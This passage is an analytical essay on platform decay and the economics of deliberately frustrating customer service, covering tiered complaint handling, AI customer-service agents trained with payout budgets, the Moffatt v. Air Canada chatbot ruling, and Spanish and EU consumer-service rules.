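He also suggests judging whether users have been exploited by how the value they get changes over the platform's whole life. Generous early terms followed by tougher ones can be acceptable if the service keeps becoming more valuable. The risk of exploitation is greatest when the early deal was poor and the later terms are harsh. By this standard, a price rise alone is not decay. The users in the example paid $1 a month for two years for something worth between $6 and $15, and lost most of that benefit only afterwards.

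### When competition makes a service worse

Doctorow's remedy for decay is to restore the constraints, some of which have grown stronger. Google lost three monopoly cases in the 18 months before his 2025 talk. The European Union's Digital Markets Act now forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products and requires them to make switching easier. 404 Media reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion in penalties over claims that it had endangered children. These cases show that regulation can still be expensive for a large platform, but they don't show that its users now get a better service.

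The more fundamental problem Belleflamme raises is that fierce competition can also ruin a service. His example is food delivery in China, where Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale promised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in subsidies, and Meituan responded with free orders, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025).

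Customers liked the discounts, but Belleflamme writes that the companies squeezed restaurants and other merchants, drove down riders' pay and reduced their own profits. He expects platforms competing this way to cut corners on service quality and innovation as well. Network effects then spread the damage, because poorly paid riders leave or hurry, deliveries get worse, customers order less, and the remaining riders earn even less.

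In March 2026, government agencies in Beijing summoned 12 platforms, including Meituan and JD.com. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) lists the officials' complaints, among them forced pricing policies, interference in how merchants ran their shops, and deceptive "value-added" services.

This case does not fit the three stages. The owners did not claw back value, since the companies were losing money, and merchants suffered while the platforms were still generous to users. Doctorow could reply that all three companies were in the first stage, paying to lock people in, and that whichever one wins will then squeeze customers. The companies' willingness to lose so much money suggests they expect to earn it back somehow.

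The case is clearer evidence against the idea that competition alone is enough, but Doctorow does not hold that view. In his lecture he says he does not want companies to compete at invading people's privacy, and he welcomes the collapse of many small European advertising firms after the EU tightened its privacy law. In a price war, something other than competition has to limit what companies may do to merchants and riders.

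Belleflamme concludes that decay is a strong tendency but not inevitable. He expects a monopoly to decline slowly and persistently, and very fierce competition to cause a faster race to the bottom. He notes that some large platforms have maintained or improved what they offer.

### The quarrel over satisfaction scores

Testing the thesis that services get worse over time requires a measure of how good they were before. As evidence that they have not got worse, Thelot cites ACSI's 2026 entertainment study, based on 30,886 completed surveys. Social media scored 75 out of 100, one point more than in 2025 and its highest score since ACSI began rating the industry in 2010.

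The 30,886 surveys cover five industries, including television and online betting, so only some concern social media. Instagram, Thelot's main example, scored 76 in both years. Facebook rose from 70 to 72 but stayed below the average.

404 Media accuses Thelot of cherry-picking. It points out that customers rated things like how fast the app loads and how easy it is to navigate, and says that nobody hates Instagram because of its loading speed. It contrasts those ratings with a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 35% of Americans said social media stressed them out and 52% said they spent too much time on it, and a Pew poll in which about six in ten supported banning social media for children under 16.

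This criticism is only partly right. ACSI estimates overall satisfaction from customers' expectations and their views of quality and value, and reports ratings of individual features separately. Some of those features are close to what Doctorow complains about, and ratings for the balance between ads and other content, the trustworthiness of ads and the relevance of what people see all rose in 2026.

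The polls that 404 Media cites are about harm and regret, so they don't measure decay either. The thesis concerns whether users get less from the service than they used to. A parent can think that Instagram harms teenagers and also find that it works better than it did five years ago.

ACSI's scores have other weaknesses as a measure of decay. The company surveys current customers, so the average leaves out dissatisfied people who quit. Satisfaction also depends partly on expectations, and people used to a feed full of ads may be content with slightly fewer. The scores move little even after large changes. When Apple raised the price of its TV service by 30%, for example, its score fell from 77 to 75. A one-point rise for social media is therefore very weak evidence of how platforms changed in a single year. The long-run record is more of a problem for Doctorow, because fifteen years of steady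 decay should have lowered the score somewhat, but it is at its peak.

The same study found a decline that seems to fit his theory better. Customers rated the features of online betting apps higher than the year before, but overall satisfaction fell from 76 to 74. Betting companies had cut their promotional spending by about 20%, and customers were also less happy with how the companies handled complaints. A bettor who lost a weekly bonus could easily see what had changed.

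Changes to a feed or a search ranking are harder to notice. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) describes enshittification as replacing one concept with another behind an unchanged screen. Pressing "follow" used to mean receiving someone's posts, and now means receiving a selection of them. Because the button hasn't changed, many people don't know what they have lost and cannot report it in a survey.

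Complaints are not reliable evidence of decay either. When Facebook introduced its News Feed, users demanded that the company remove it. Facebook added privacy controls but kept the feed, judging that people liked it more than they said. The technology newsletter Stratechery argues that the next fifteen years proved Facebook right, and Thelot would say the same of later changes. But users objected to the News Feed when it was new, before they had much chance to become dependent on it.

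A better measure would be how well the service performs the same task each year. Doctorow cites studies that found the first result in an Amazon search costs 29% more, on average, than the best match, which is typically seventeen places down the page. Those figures show that the search serves shoppers badly, but only the same test from ten years earlier could show that it has got worse. Companies' internal documents can also help. Doctorow says memos from the Google cases show that the company deliberately made its search results less accurate so that people would search more often and see more ads. If he has read them correctly, they are evidence of intent, which a customer survey could not provide.

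## Why a firm may profit from bad customer service, with or without AI

Most customer service departments are not platforms. A broadband company's call centre does not connect two groups, as Facebook connects users and advertisers, and it does not become more useful to each customer as more people call it. Doctorow's three stages do not clearly apply there, because the company has no business customers to favour and later exploit.

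Two parts of his thesis still apply. Customers often cannot leave easily, for instance because their contract has a year to run or only one airline flies the route. A firm can also gain when a customer gives up. Even in a competitive market, a customer seeking a refund is partly locked in, because only the firm that took their money can return it.

### First-level agents who may not pay

In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, published in Marketing Science, marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu (2019) modeled this mathematically. Both had personal reasons for their interest, as Zhu had been fighting an airline and Dukes a bank, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020).

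Dukes and Zhu's model starts from the refund limits that contact centres set for first-level agents. A customer who wants more has to escalate the claim to a manager, and the extra time and frustration this causes are called the hassle cost. A customer escalates only if the extra redress is worth more than that cost.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose first-level agents can offer a $15 voucher, managers can pay a claim in full, and reaching a manager takes an hour, which customers value at $20. A customer with a $30 claim would gain only $15 by escalating, so they take the voucher. A customer with an $80 claim would gain $65, so they escalate and receive the full amount. A third customer has made up an $80 claim, which a manager would believe one time in four. Escalating would gain them only $16.25 on average (0.25 × $65), so they also take the voucher.

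The tiers screen out both small claims and false ones, and Dukes and Zhu's main result is that a firm can be more profitable with them. The firm doesn't have to refuse anybody outright. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an earlier version, looks for the structure that pays out least "subject to honoring legitimate complaints". Every customer with a valid claim can still get it paid, and the firm saves money on those who decide that claiming isn't worth the trouble.

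The two researchers also interviewed managers and examined customer service departments at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. *Why is customer service so bad?* describes an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products. Its first-level agents could replace an item or check on an order, but they were not allowed to give refunds. They told callers who insisted on one to phone the American headquarters during business hours.

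### When the strategy pays

Obstructing claims is profitable only if few frustrated customers leave. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay*, write that companies without much competition are more likely to use tiered customer service and profit from smaller payouts. They think this explains why airlines, cable companies and internet providers do so badly in surveys.

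Zhu adds in a University of Minnesota statement that firms that rely on customers staying for years use fewer tiers and offer more redress, but probably charge higher prices to pay for it. Locked-in customers also stay for years, but they may still get the worst service because they don't stay by choice. A bank that has to win its customers' loyalty has a reason to pay their claims, while the only broadband company in a town does not.

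Because of the price effect, poor redress is not always a bad deal for customers. A budget airline that makes refunds difficult can sell cheaper tickets, and some passengers would choose that. But passengers comparing fares usually can't see how hard it is to get a refund.

Hassle costs differ between people, so two customers with the same claim may receive different refunds. Dukes and Zhu cite research that older people find online complaint processes harder and that Black and Latino Americans are less inclined to complain than white graduates. They infer that tiered customer service probably leads to lower refunds for these groups, but they did not compare the refunds that different groups received.

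Firms also have a legitimate reason to make claims harder, which is fraud. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), an interview study of merchants and platform workers, describes buyers who use AI-generated images to claim refunds for defects that don't exist. Merchants complained that platforms paid even when they suspected a fake, and that closed disputes stayed closed even after an inspection of the returned goods had exposed the fraud. One interviewee admitted that labelling a claim as suspected AI was "just a stalling tactic", because nobody could check it. Such delays discourage some honest buyers as well as some fraudsters.

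### What the model does not establish

According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, Dukes and Zhu drew on anecdotes and published reports, and used the model to work out what a profit-seeking firm would do. They did not measure customer service across industries. Their interviews show that tiers with payout limits exist, and the model shows that such tiers can be profitable, but neither shows how many firms adopted them for that reason. *Why Is Customer Service So Bad?*, USC's version of their article, attributes deliberate obstruction only to "a subset of companies".

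A firm may also have an innocent reason to use tiers. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a firm in which cheaper staff or chatbots handle simple requests and pass the rest to expensive experts. This firm earns money when it solves a customer's problem, so it gains nothing when people give up, yet it still uses tiers. An outsider therefore can't infer a firm's motive from its use of first-level agents alone.

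The payout limits are more revealing. If a firm spends $12 of a manager's time approving a $10 refund that is plainly due, the limit doesn't save labour, so it makes sense only if it deters enough other claims, honest or false, to cover the cost.

### Obstruction that nobody ordered

The journalist Chris Colin spent months trying to get Ford to deal with a car that had lost power, steering and brakes at about 40 miles an hour. The company would not honour the warranty until a mechanic could reproduce the fault, and none could. In *That Dropped Call With Customer Service?*, which The Atlantic published in June 2025, he reports that some of the obstacles customers face are deliberate, or at least convenient for the company. Understaffing lengthens the wait until some callers give up, and cheap phone carriers drop other calls.

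His main source was Amas Tenumah, who had spent two decades in call centres, first answering phones and later setting up the centres for companies. On 99% Invisible's *Your Call Is Important to Us*, Colin said that Tenumah laughed when asked whether dropped calls were accidental. Managers penalise human agents whose average call is too long, and hanging up on a caller brings the average down. Agents also face penalties for escalating too often or giving too many credits, the industry's word for refunds and other payments to customers.

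Colin thinks executives set a target for costs or credits without asking for bad service, managers pass it down, and human agents find a way to meet it. He calls this "hard to prove", because the agent who hangs up on a customer may not know why the target exists, and the executive who set it may not know about the hang-ups.

His evidence comes largely from one insider and the call-centre workers he interviewed, so it shows that such practices exist but not how common they are. He also mentions two cases with more of a public record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, took action against Toyota over a refund hotline that, he says, customers could not get through to. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had saved millions of dollars by rejecting claims that no doctor had read, knowing that few customers would appeal. Cigna disputes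 this.

Not all bad service is profitable. When a human agent hangs up to keep their average call time down, the caller may phone again, and the firm pays for two calls. An AI agent earns no bonus, which removes this reason for hanging up, but its vendor may have a similar incentive if the contract counts a customer's silence as a resolution.

### What the firm saves when customers give up

A firm that obstructs customers can save money by spending less on handling their contacts and by paying out less. In The Jim Rutt Show episode *Chris Colin on Why Customer Service Sucks*, the host, a former chief executive, compared these to two separate dials. The two savings sometimes conflict, because a firm may spend more time on the phone to wear down a customer with an expensive claim.

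Suppose 1,000 customers have valid claims of $40 each, and handling a claim costs $5. A firm that pays everyone promptly spends $45,000. If it makes the process so tiresome that 40% of customers give up before anyone handles their claim, it spends $27,000, which is $18,000 less.

Some of these customers will take their business elsewhere. If each would have brought $300 in future profit, the firm loses its saving once 60 more of them leave than would have left with easy service, which is 6% of the claimants. The general rule is

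break-even share of claimants who leave = share who give up × (claim + handling cost) ÷ future profit per customer

and here it gives 0.40 × $45 / $300 = 6%. If 10% leave, obstruction loses the firm $12,000 overall. If only 2% leave, because the rest have no good alternative, the firm gains $12,000.

Now suppose that an AI agent cuts the handling cost from $5 to $0.50. Easy service then costs $40,500 and obstruction costs $24,300, so the firm still saves $16,200 by obstructing. Labour made up only $2,000 of the original $18,000 saving, and the AI agent reduces that part to $200. The other $16,000 is money the firm owes its customers and does not pay, so the AI agent leaves that incentive for bad service unchanged.

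AI can make obstruction more attractive by lowering the cost of handling customer contacts. The example so far assumes that customers who give up cost the firm nothing, but the firm still has to handle their contacts. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites a 2010 study which found that a third of complaining customers had to call at least twice. In the last row of the table, customers who give up do so after one contact, and the others need two contacts to get paid.

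| How the firm treats the 1,000 claims | Cost with human agents ($5 a contact) | Saving | Cost with an AI agent ($0.50 a contact) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone after one contact | $45,000 | none | $40,500 | none |
| 40% give up before any contact | $27,000 | $18,000 | $24,300 | $16,200 |
| 40% give up after one contact, the rest need two | $32,000 | $13,000 | $24,800 | $15,700 |

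Obstructing customers saves a firm money but also creates extra contacts, and handling these with human agents uses up much of the saving. An AI agent handles them at almost no cost, so automation makes obstruction more profitable.

The result is different when no money is at stake. If 1,000 customers only want to know how to set up a router, and 400 of them give up, the firm saves $2,000 with human agents and $200 with an AI agent. With the AI agent, losing one customer worth $300 would cost more than the firm saved, so the firm should answer everyone. How much AI improves service may therefore depend on what customers are asking for.

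A firm may also obstruct claims even when it would earn more by paying them. The $18,000 saved appears in this year's accounts, while the lost profit is spread over several years, and nobody records why a customer left. Colin and Rutt both say that chief executives' short tenures make this worse.

### An AI agent with a payout budget

Dukes and Zhu already described chatbots as first-level agents in 2019. They wrote that some systems monitor a caller's tone and rate of speech, and transfer the call only when the customer sounds angry enough to leave. Such a system compensates customers who complain loudly more than polite customers with the same claim.

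Managers have had to control human agents' payouts to customers indirectly, through targets and penalties. A firm can train an AI agent to stay within a budget. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained this way at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company. The agent settled disputes over late, damaged or missing food, and could issue vouchers as compensation.

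The agent practised on customers simulated by another language model. It earned a reward when the customer ended the conversation satisfied and when the agent's replies followed the company's standards, and it lost some of that reward for issuing a voucher. The researchers set a ceiling of 30% on the share of conversations that could end with a voucher. During training, the penalty grew when the agent went over the ceiling and shrank when it stayed under.

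Gao and colleagues trained two models and tested them on two sets of simulated disputes. In the harder set, the larger trained model gave a voucher in 27.5% of conversations, while four large models without this training gave one in 70% to 93%. The trained model also scored higher on customer satisfaction, with 3.05 out of five against at most 2.18 for the other four. Gao and colleagues call a problem solved through unnecessary compensation a "false success".

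The large models were probably too generous, since they paid nearly everyone and still left customers unhappy. But the 30% ceiling limits the share of conversations that end in a payment, regardless of what customers are owed. If half of the customers had a valid claim, an agent that kept to the ceiling would have to refuse some valid claims. The paper does not compare what customers received with what they were owed. The satisfaction scores also come from a language model acting as a customer, and a real customer might be less satisfied after learning later that they had been owed a refund.

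Without the penalty, a smaller model gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations and scored 2.60 for satisfaction. With the adjustable penalty, the figures were 30.8% and 2.74, and with a fixed penalty they were 24.6% and 2.52. So the payout rate depends closely on how developers set up the training, and a firm could choose a generous rate as easily as a stingy one.

Written instructions can have a similar effect. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, the simulated complaint agent that cut its offer on an airport lounge membership from $300 to $200 was instructed to use the "minimum necessary remedy". It was also instructed to be fair and to make no unjustified promises. A sensible manager might tell a human agent the same thing, but a human agent can take pity on a customer, although Tenumah told Colin that call centres try to train agents not to.

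### Work that firms don't care about

Doctorow thinks AI agents will be bad because companies had already made the service they replace bad on purpose. In *Which jobs can be replaced with AI?* (2025), an essay in his newsletter *Pluralistic*, he argues that companies spent decades stripping human agents of authority until they existed only so that the company could claim to have a customer service department. A chatbot, he says, could then do the job just as badly for less money. In 2026 he described the same sequence, in which firms first moved the work to overseas call centres, where scripts prevented agents from solving problems, and then replaced those agents with software.

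Doctorow's example is Air Canada. He writes that its chatbots gave passengers wrong advice that cost them money, and that the airline kept the money every time except once, when a passenger persisted through eight weeks of internal appeals and then went to a regulator. This account fits the Dukes and Zhu model, since the only passenger who got paid was the one willing to bear the most hassle. But Doctorow gives no count of the other passengers, so his claim that none of them succeeded is unsupported.

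Parts of his sequence match what firms have done. Outsourcers' staff follow scripts, the outsourcers' clients limit what those staff may pay out, and Commonwealth Bank replaced contractors in Johannesburg with software. But firms also use scripts because their staff are new, and wages alone explain much of the move abroad. Customers on Taobao rated the AI agent well below people doing the same scripted work, so those workers were doing something customers valued.

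Some firms also behave as if they care about quality. Nubank and T-Tech ran live tests of customer satisfaction, and Klarna started hiring human agents again after its chief executive decided that quality had suffered. Doctorow could reply that pleasing customers costs little compared with compensating them, so a firm can want customers to leave a chat happy but without a refund.

### Cheap attention

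Sarah Wang of a16z argues the opposite, that large companies want to treat customers well. But personal attention requires people, and a company that earns little from each customer cannot afford enough of them. Luxury businesses such as Hermès can, so their clients get a concierge who remembers their preferences and contacts them before they have a problem, while other companies' customers get a phone menu.

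Wang thinks AI makes attention cheap enough for every business to offer a concierge. An AI agent could notice that a payment had failed and contact the customer before they got frustrated. She expects people to use far more of this service than they do now, because she thinks most customers have always wanted it. a16z has invested in Decagon, so it profits if companies believe her.

Her explanation covers only the labour motive, which accounts for $2,000 of the $18,000 saving in the worked example. It fits the router question well but a disputed refund badly, because answering the customer more cheaply doesn't make the refund any smaller.

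Dada and colleagues show how the labour argument can work even for customers who still need a person. In their numerical examples, adding a chatbot sometimes leaves staffing unchanged and gives the firm a reason to let human agents spend longer on each request before passing it on, so service quality rises. But their model assumes that the firm earns revenue by resolving requests and that customers can see how good each channel is. Dukes and Zhu, by contrast, study claims that cost the firm money to settle. Much of the disagreement between the optimists and Doctorow is about how many contacts earn the firm revenue when resolved and how many cost it money.

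Wang also argues that support and sales will merge, because a good concierge is also a salesperson. This could weaken the redress motive. If good treatment led customers to buy more, raising future profit from $300 to $600 each, the firm in the example would lose its saving from obstruction when 3% of claimants left, instead of 6%. But a company that knows each customer's history could also learn which customers accept half a refund without arguing. The concierge would work for the company, and customers could not see its instructions.

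### Telling the two accounts apart

Both sides can explain why a firm reports higher customer satisfaction after replacing its call centre with an AI agent. The table lists observations on which they should disagree.

| Observation after a firm adopts an AI agent | Expected if labour cost was the main obstacle | Expected if the firm gains when customers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money owed that customers receive | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
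| Claims that customers start and abandon | Fall sharply, because nobody waits in a queue | Stay common, especially where customers cannot leave |
| Reaching a human agent who can pay | Gets easier, as staff have fewer routine contacts | Gets harder |
| Refunds for mistakes the customer has not noticed | Become common, because software can find them cheaply | Stay rare |
| Polite and angry customers with the same claim | Receive the same amount | Angry customers receive more |

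None of these is conclusive alone. Payouts could fall because the software catches more fake photographs, so an independent reviewer would have to judge a sample of claims. Some customers abandon a claim because they found the answer on a help page. Being able to reach a person matters less if the AI agent has the authority to pay in full.

The fourth observation is probably the most telling, because laziness and fraud cannot explain it. A company whose software can detect a failed payment and message the customer at once can also detect a double charge. If it uses the software only for failed payments, the cost of paying attention to customers' accounts was not what kept it from catching double charges.

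Comparing markets would also help. Dukes and Zhu's model implies that the same AI agent should produce better redress where customers can choose among several suppliers than where they have only one. Zhu made a similar prediction in 2020, when he told The Minnesota Star Tribune that Amazon's customer service would get worse once the company had enough market power and turned its attention to profit. That is close to Doctorow's account of how platforms decay, and a researcher could test Zhu's prediction by filing the same kinds of complaint with Amazon every year.

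### Locked in to the AI vendor

The firm can also become a captive customer of the company that supplies its AI agent. Wang hopes that Decagon's agents will become the "primary interface between a business and its customers". A supplier in that position would be hard to replace.

A firm can change the language model itself fairly easily, as Nubank did when it replaced GPT-5.2 with a version of Qwen. The work around the model is harder to transfer to a new vendor. Somebody has to connect the agent to the firm's order and payment systems, rewrite the firm's procedures so the agent can follow them, and test the result. Dada and colleagues interviewed BlackBeltHelp, which runs support for universities and colleges. Its clients pay engineers to train a chatbot, starting with the most frequent questions and adding rarer ones over time, rather than paying for each resolved request. A firm that changes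 vendor may have to pay for much of this work again.

Switching costs tend to deter small firms more than large ones. Suppose a vendor raises its price from $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution while a rival still charges $0.99. A firm with 50,000 resolutions a year would save $25,500 a year by switching. If switching cost $150,000, the firm would need almost six years to recover that, so it would probably stay. A firm with five million resolutions a year would save $2.55 million a year, and would recover even a $1 million switching cost in about five months.

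Dismissing human agents further weakens the firm's position with its vendor. While the firm still has agents, it can respond to a price rise by sending them more customer inquiries, which limits what the vendor can charge. Once they are gone, the firm would first have to recruit and train replacements, and the vendor can add that cost to its price.

So far this risk is theoretical, and Fin's unchanged price is no evidence of it. AI could also reduce the cost of switching by doing the set-up work, though in Sierra's tests models still built poor service agents on their own.

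Doctorow's three stages might fit an AI vendor better than they fit the firms it serves. Decagon's clients include Avis and Hertz, which compete to rent out cars. At present its agents serve each client separately, and people renting a car have no relationship with Decagon. If they started asking one AI agent to find and book a car, the agent's owner would stand between customers and businesses and could charge the businesses for access to customers. That would make the owner a platform in Doctorow's sense. Wang calls the opportunity "the relationship layer for all of commerce".

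A client can make it cheaper to switch vendors by keeping its procedures, conversation records and test cases in a form that another vendor can use. It can also keep enough experienced human agents to handle customer contacts during the switch.

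## What holds firms back: competition, law, customers' own tools and workers

Bad service is profitable only while nothing outside the firm makes it expensive. Doctorow's four constraints on platforms were competition, regulation, interoperability and workers' power. All four can also act on a customer service department, though interoperability there takes the form of software that deals with the firm on the customer's behalf.

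### Do customers leave?

Firms rarely publish what customers do after a bad contact. The live trials at Taobao, T-Tech and Nubank reported ratings, containment and repeat contacts, none of which shows whether a dissatisfied customer later bought from someone else. Klarna comes closest to a test, because shoppers can usually choose another way to pay at the same checkout. Its chief executive admitted in May 2025 that quality had suffered, yet purchases through Klarna were 32% higher at the end of that year than a year earlier. Customers did not visibly leave in large numbers, but fast growth can hide many departures, and Klarna had by then started hiring human agents again.

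People who can't easily leave a company tend to complain to the authorities instead. The preamble to Spain's new customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), describes customers who phone repeatedly and get contradictory answers. It calls customer service failings especially serious in continuous services such as telecoms and utilities. In the United States, the telecoms regulator's proposal *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (FCC, 2026) cites numerous complaints about phone and cable companies' foreign call centres. Complaints are an imperfect measure of lock-in, since almost every household has these contracts and gets a monthly bill.

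Switching costs explain only part of the difference between industries. Industries also differ in the break-even share, which is the share of claimants who must leave before obstruction becomes unprofitable. That share depends on the size of the claim and on how much the firm expects to earn from the customer. The table uses invented figures and assumes, as before, that 40% of claimants give up and that handling a claim costs $5.

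| Firm | Claim | Future profit per customer | Share of claimants who must leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | $40 | $300 | 6% |
| Broadband company | $40 | $900 | 2% |
| Insurer | $2,000 | $300 | 267% |

The broadband company loses more than the shop when a customer leaves, because a subscriber pays every month for years. If even 2% of its claimants left over a disputed bill, obstruction would lose it money. It would therefore profit from obstruction only where almost nobody can leave, for example in a town with a single supplier.

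The insurer could lose every claimant and still profit from obstruction, however easy it was to switch, because one claim is worth more than years of premiums. To make obstruction unprofitable, it would have to lose about 2.7 customers for each claimant, which could happen only if people heard about other people's claims. Competition therefore protects customers best when the sums are small and they buy often, while large, rare claims need some other protection, usually the law.

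### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Another page on the website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduced rate the day before the return flight, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023.

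An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides did not settle. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision came fifteen months after Moffatt first applied for a refund.

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt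 could have found the right answer on the other page, since a customer has no reason to think one part of a website more reliable than another.

The chatbot in the ruling probably did not use a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rivers' reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it would apply at least as well to an AI agent that can change a booking.

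A firm with a better legal defence might still win a similar case. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether such terms could protect the airline. A firm could also warn customers that its AI agent makes mistakes, then argue that relying on it was unreasonable. Small-claims decisions also do not bind other courts. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a customer who gets the same wrong advice from a voice agent may have no proof of it.

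Doctorow draws a gloomier lesson from the fact that only one passenger pursued a refund to the end. In Pluralistic's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, he guesses that the chatbot misled hundreds or thousands of others. His claim that the airline had replaced its human staff with chatbots is hard to square with the decision, which says Moffatt phoned a representative on the day of the first booking. But his point about incentives is sound, because a firm can profit from wrong advice if few customers pursue refunds. If wrong advice costs 1,000 passengers $650 each and one of them wins a case like Moffatt's, the firm pays that passenger about $800 and keeps $649,350 from the other 999. A court would have to award the one successful passenger about $650,000 to take away the whole gain.

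Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking an AI agent's work takes human time, which stays expensive while the agent's own work gets cheaper. A firm therefore profits from deploying agents it hasn't checked, as long as other people bear the cost of the mistakes. The paper recommends liability rules that make the firm pay. Its model is theoretical, covers AI agents in general and includes no data on customer service, but Moffatt's case shows that such rules work only if enough of the injured customers make claims.

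### Spain: a person within three minutes

Lawmakers can also regulate the service itself, so that customers don't have to sue. Spain's law does this in more detail than the other rules described here. It covers firms of any size in water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services. It also covers any other consumer business with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover, or more than €43 million in assets.

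Firms may use chatbots, but not as the only form of service. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. If that person doesn't help, the customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call. If no supervisor is available within three minutes, the firm may call back on the same working day. Firms may not hang up because a customer has waited too long.

The right to a supervisor directly counters the tiered customer service that Dukes and Zhu modelled. If customers can reach a manager in three minutes, far fewer will settle for a voucher. But the law does not require the supervisor to have authority to pay, so a firm could comply by hiring supervisors with low refund limits.

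Other articles of the law affect business models more than call handling. Firms may not charge for customer service or earn extra income from it, directly or indirectly, at the customer's expense, which appears to rule out charging for access to a person. During a complaint about an interrupted basic service, the firm may not try to sell the customer anything unless the offer helps solve the problem and improves the customer's terms. This limits the merger of support and sales that Sarah Wang of a16z hopes for. When a firm refuses, it must respond to every point the customer raised and give reasons, and it must answer complaints about wrong charges within five days. The firm also has to prove that it complied with the law.

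The cost of offering customers a human agent depends on how many accept. In the earlier example of a firm with 100,000 contacts, an easy contact costs $3.60 with a human agent and $0.99 with an AI agent, so each customer who asks for a human adds $2.61 to the firm's costs. The firm's saving of $94,500 would disappear only if about 36,000 of the 40,000 customers whose problems the AI agent really solves asked for a human.

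Keeping people available is a bigger expense for a small business, relative to its size. An online shop must offer customer service whenever customers can buy, which for most websites is around the clock. Combined with the right to a person, this seems to require at least one human agent on duty at every hour, even when no customers need help. That takes about five full-time employees (8,760 hours a year, at roughly 1,700 working hours each). This would be a minor expense for a retailer with thousands of staff, but a noticeable one for an online business that passes the turnover threshold with few employees.

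The waiting-time rule is ambiguous. Firms must answer 95% of requests to speak to a person in under three minutes "on average". This could mean that 95% of customers each wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among the quickest 95% is under three minutes. On the second reading, a firm would comply if 60% of its customers had no wait and 35% waited seven minutes, since the average for that 95% would be 2.6 minutes.

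The law has been in force since 28 December 2025, but according to El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026), firms have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. There is therefore no evidence yet of its effect. From then on, firms outside finance must pay for an audit of their service measurements every year, or every two years for some smaller firms, and publish it on their websites. The audits will cover matters such as waiting times and deadlines, but the law does not require firms to report what share of the money owed to customers they actually pay.

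The new law has its biggest gaps in the sectors where customers depend most on the firm. Rules specific to telecoms and finance take precedence over it, though it amended some of them. Financial firms are exempt from its audits and penalties, and answer to their own supervisors. For other firms, the law sets no fines of its own and relies on the general consumer code and regional law. The law's effect will depend more on how strictly the authorities enforce it than on the three-minute limit.

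### Europe: help before the sale, and a label on the machine

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services, such as loans and insurance, that people buy online or by phone. National laws based on it have applied since 19 June 2026. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a customer using a firm's online tools can ask for and get human intervention before signing a contract, and afterwards "in justified cases". The Irish law firm MHC, in *New rights for financial services consumers introduced*, describes Ireland's version as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot.

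The right is strongest before a sale, when the firm wants the customer's business and would often provide a person anyway. After the sale, when the customer may have a claim, the right is conditional. Under the directive's preamble, reproduced by Eurlexa, human help at that stage must not place an "undue burden" on the firm. The preamble's examples of justified cases include renewing a contract and "major difficulties for the consumer". A rejected insurance claim could well qualify, but national authorities and courts would have to decide.

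The same directive also makes it easier to withdraw from contracts for goods and other services as well as finance. If a customer can sign a contract online and has a legal right to withdraw from it, the firm must provide a button labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The button must be available throughout the withdrawal period, usually 14 days. The customer gives their name, identifies the contract, provides an email address or similar contact detail, and confirms. The button costs little to build and removes a common reason for calling customer service. It doesn't help customers whose withdrawal period has ended, such as a broadband customer with eleven months left on a contract.

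The directive is weaker on obstruction. Firms that sell financial services online must not design their websites to manipulate customers, but each country has to act against at least one of only three named practices. A government could choose to tackle repeated pop-ups rather than firms that make it harder to cancel than to subscribe.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, as Luis Ferrer, a Spanish lawyer, explains in *El Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial entra en una nueva fase*. TIC's en la Web's *Tu chatbot de atención al cliente ya incumple la ley* (2026), a trade article, warns small businesses that the duty falls on whoever puts the chatbot on a website. But the Act places it on the provider of the system, who must design the chatbot to inform people unless this is already obvious.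 A business should therefore check that its vendor has done so, and one that built its own chatbot may count as the provider.

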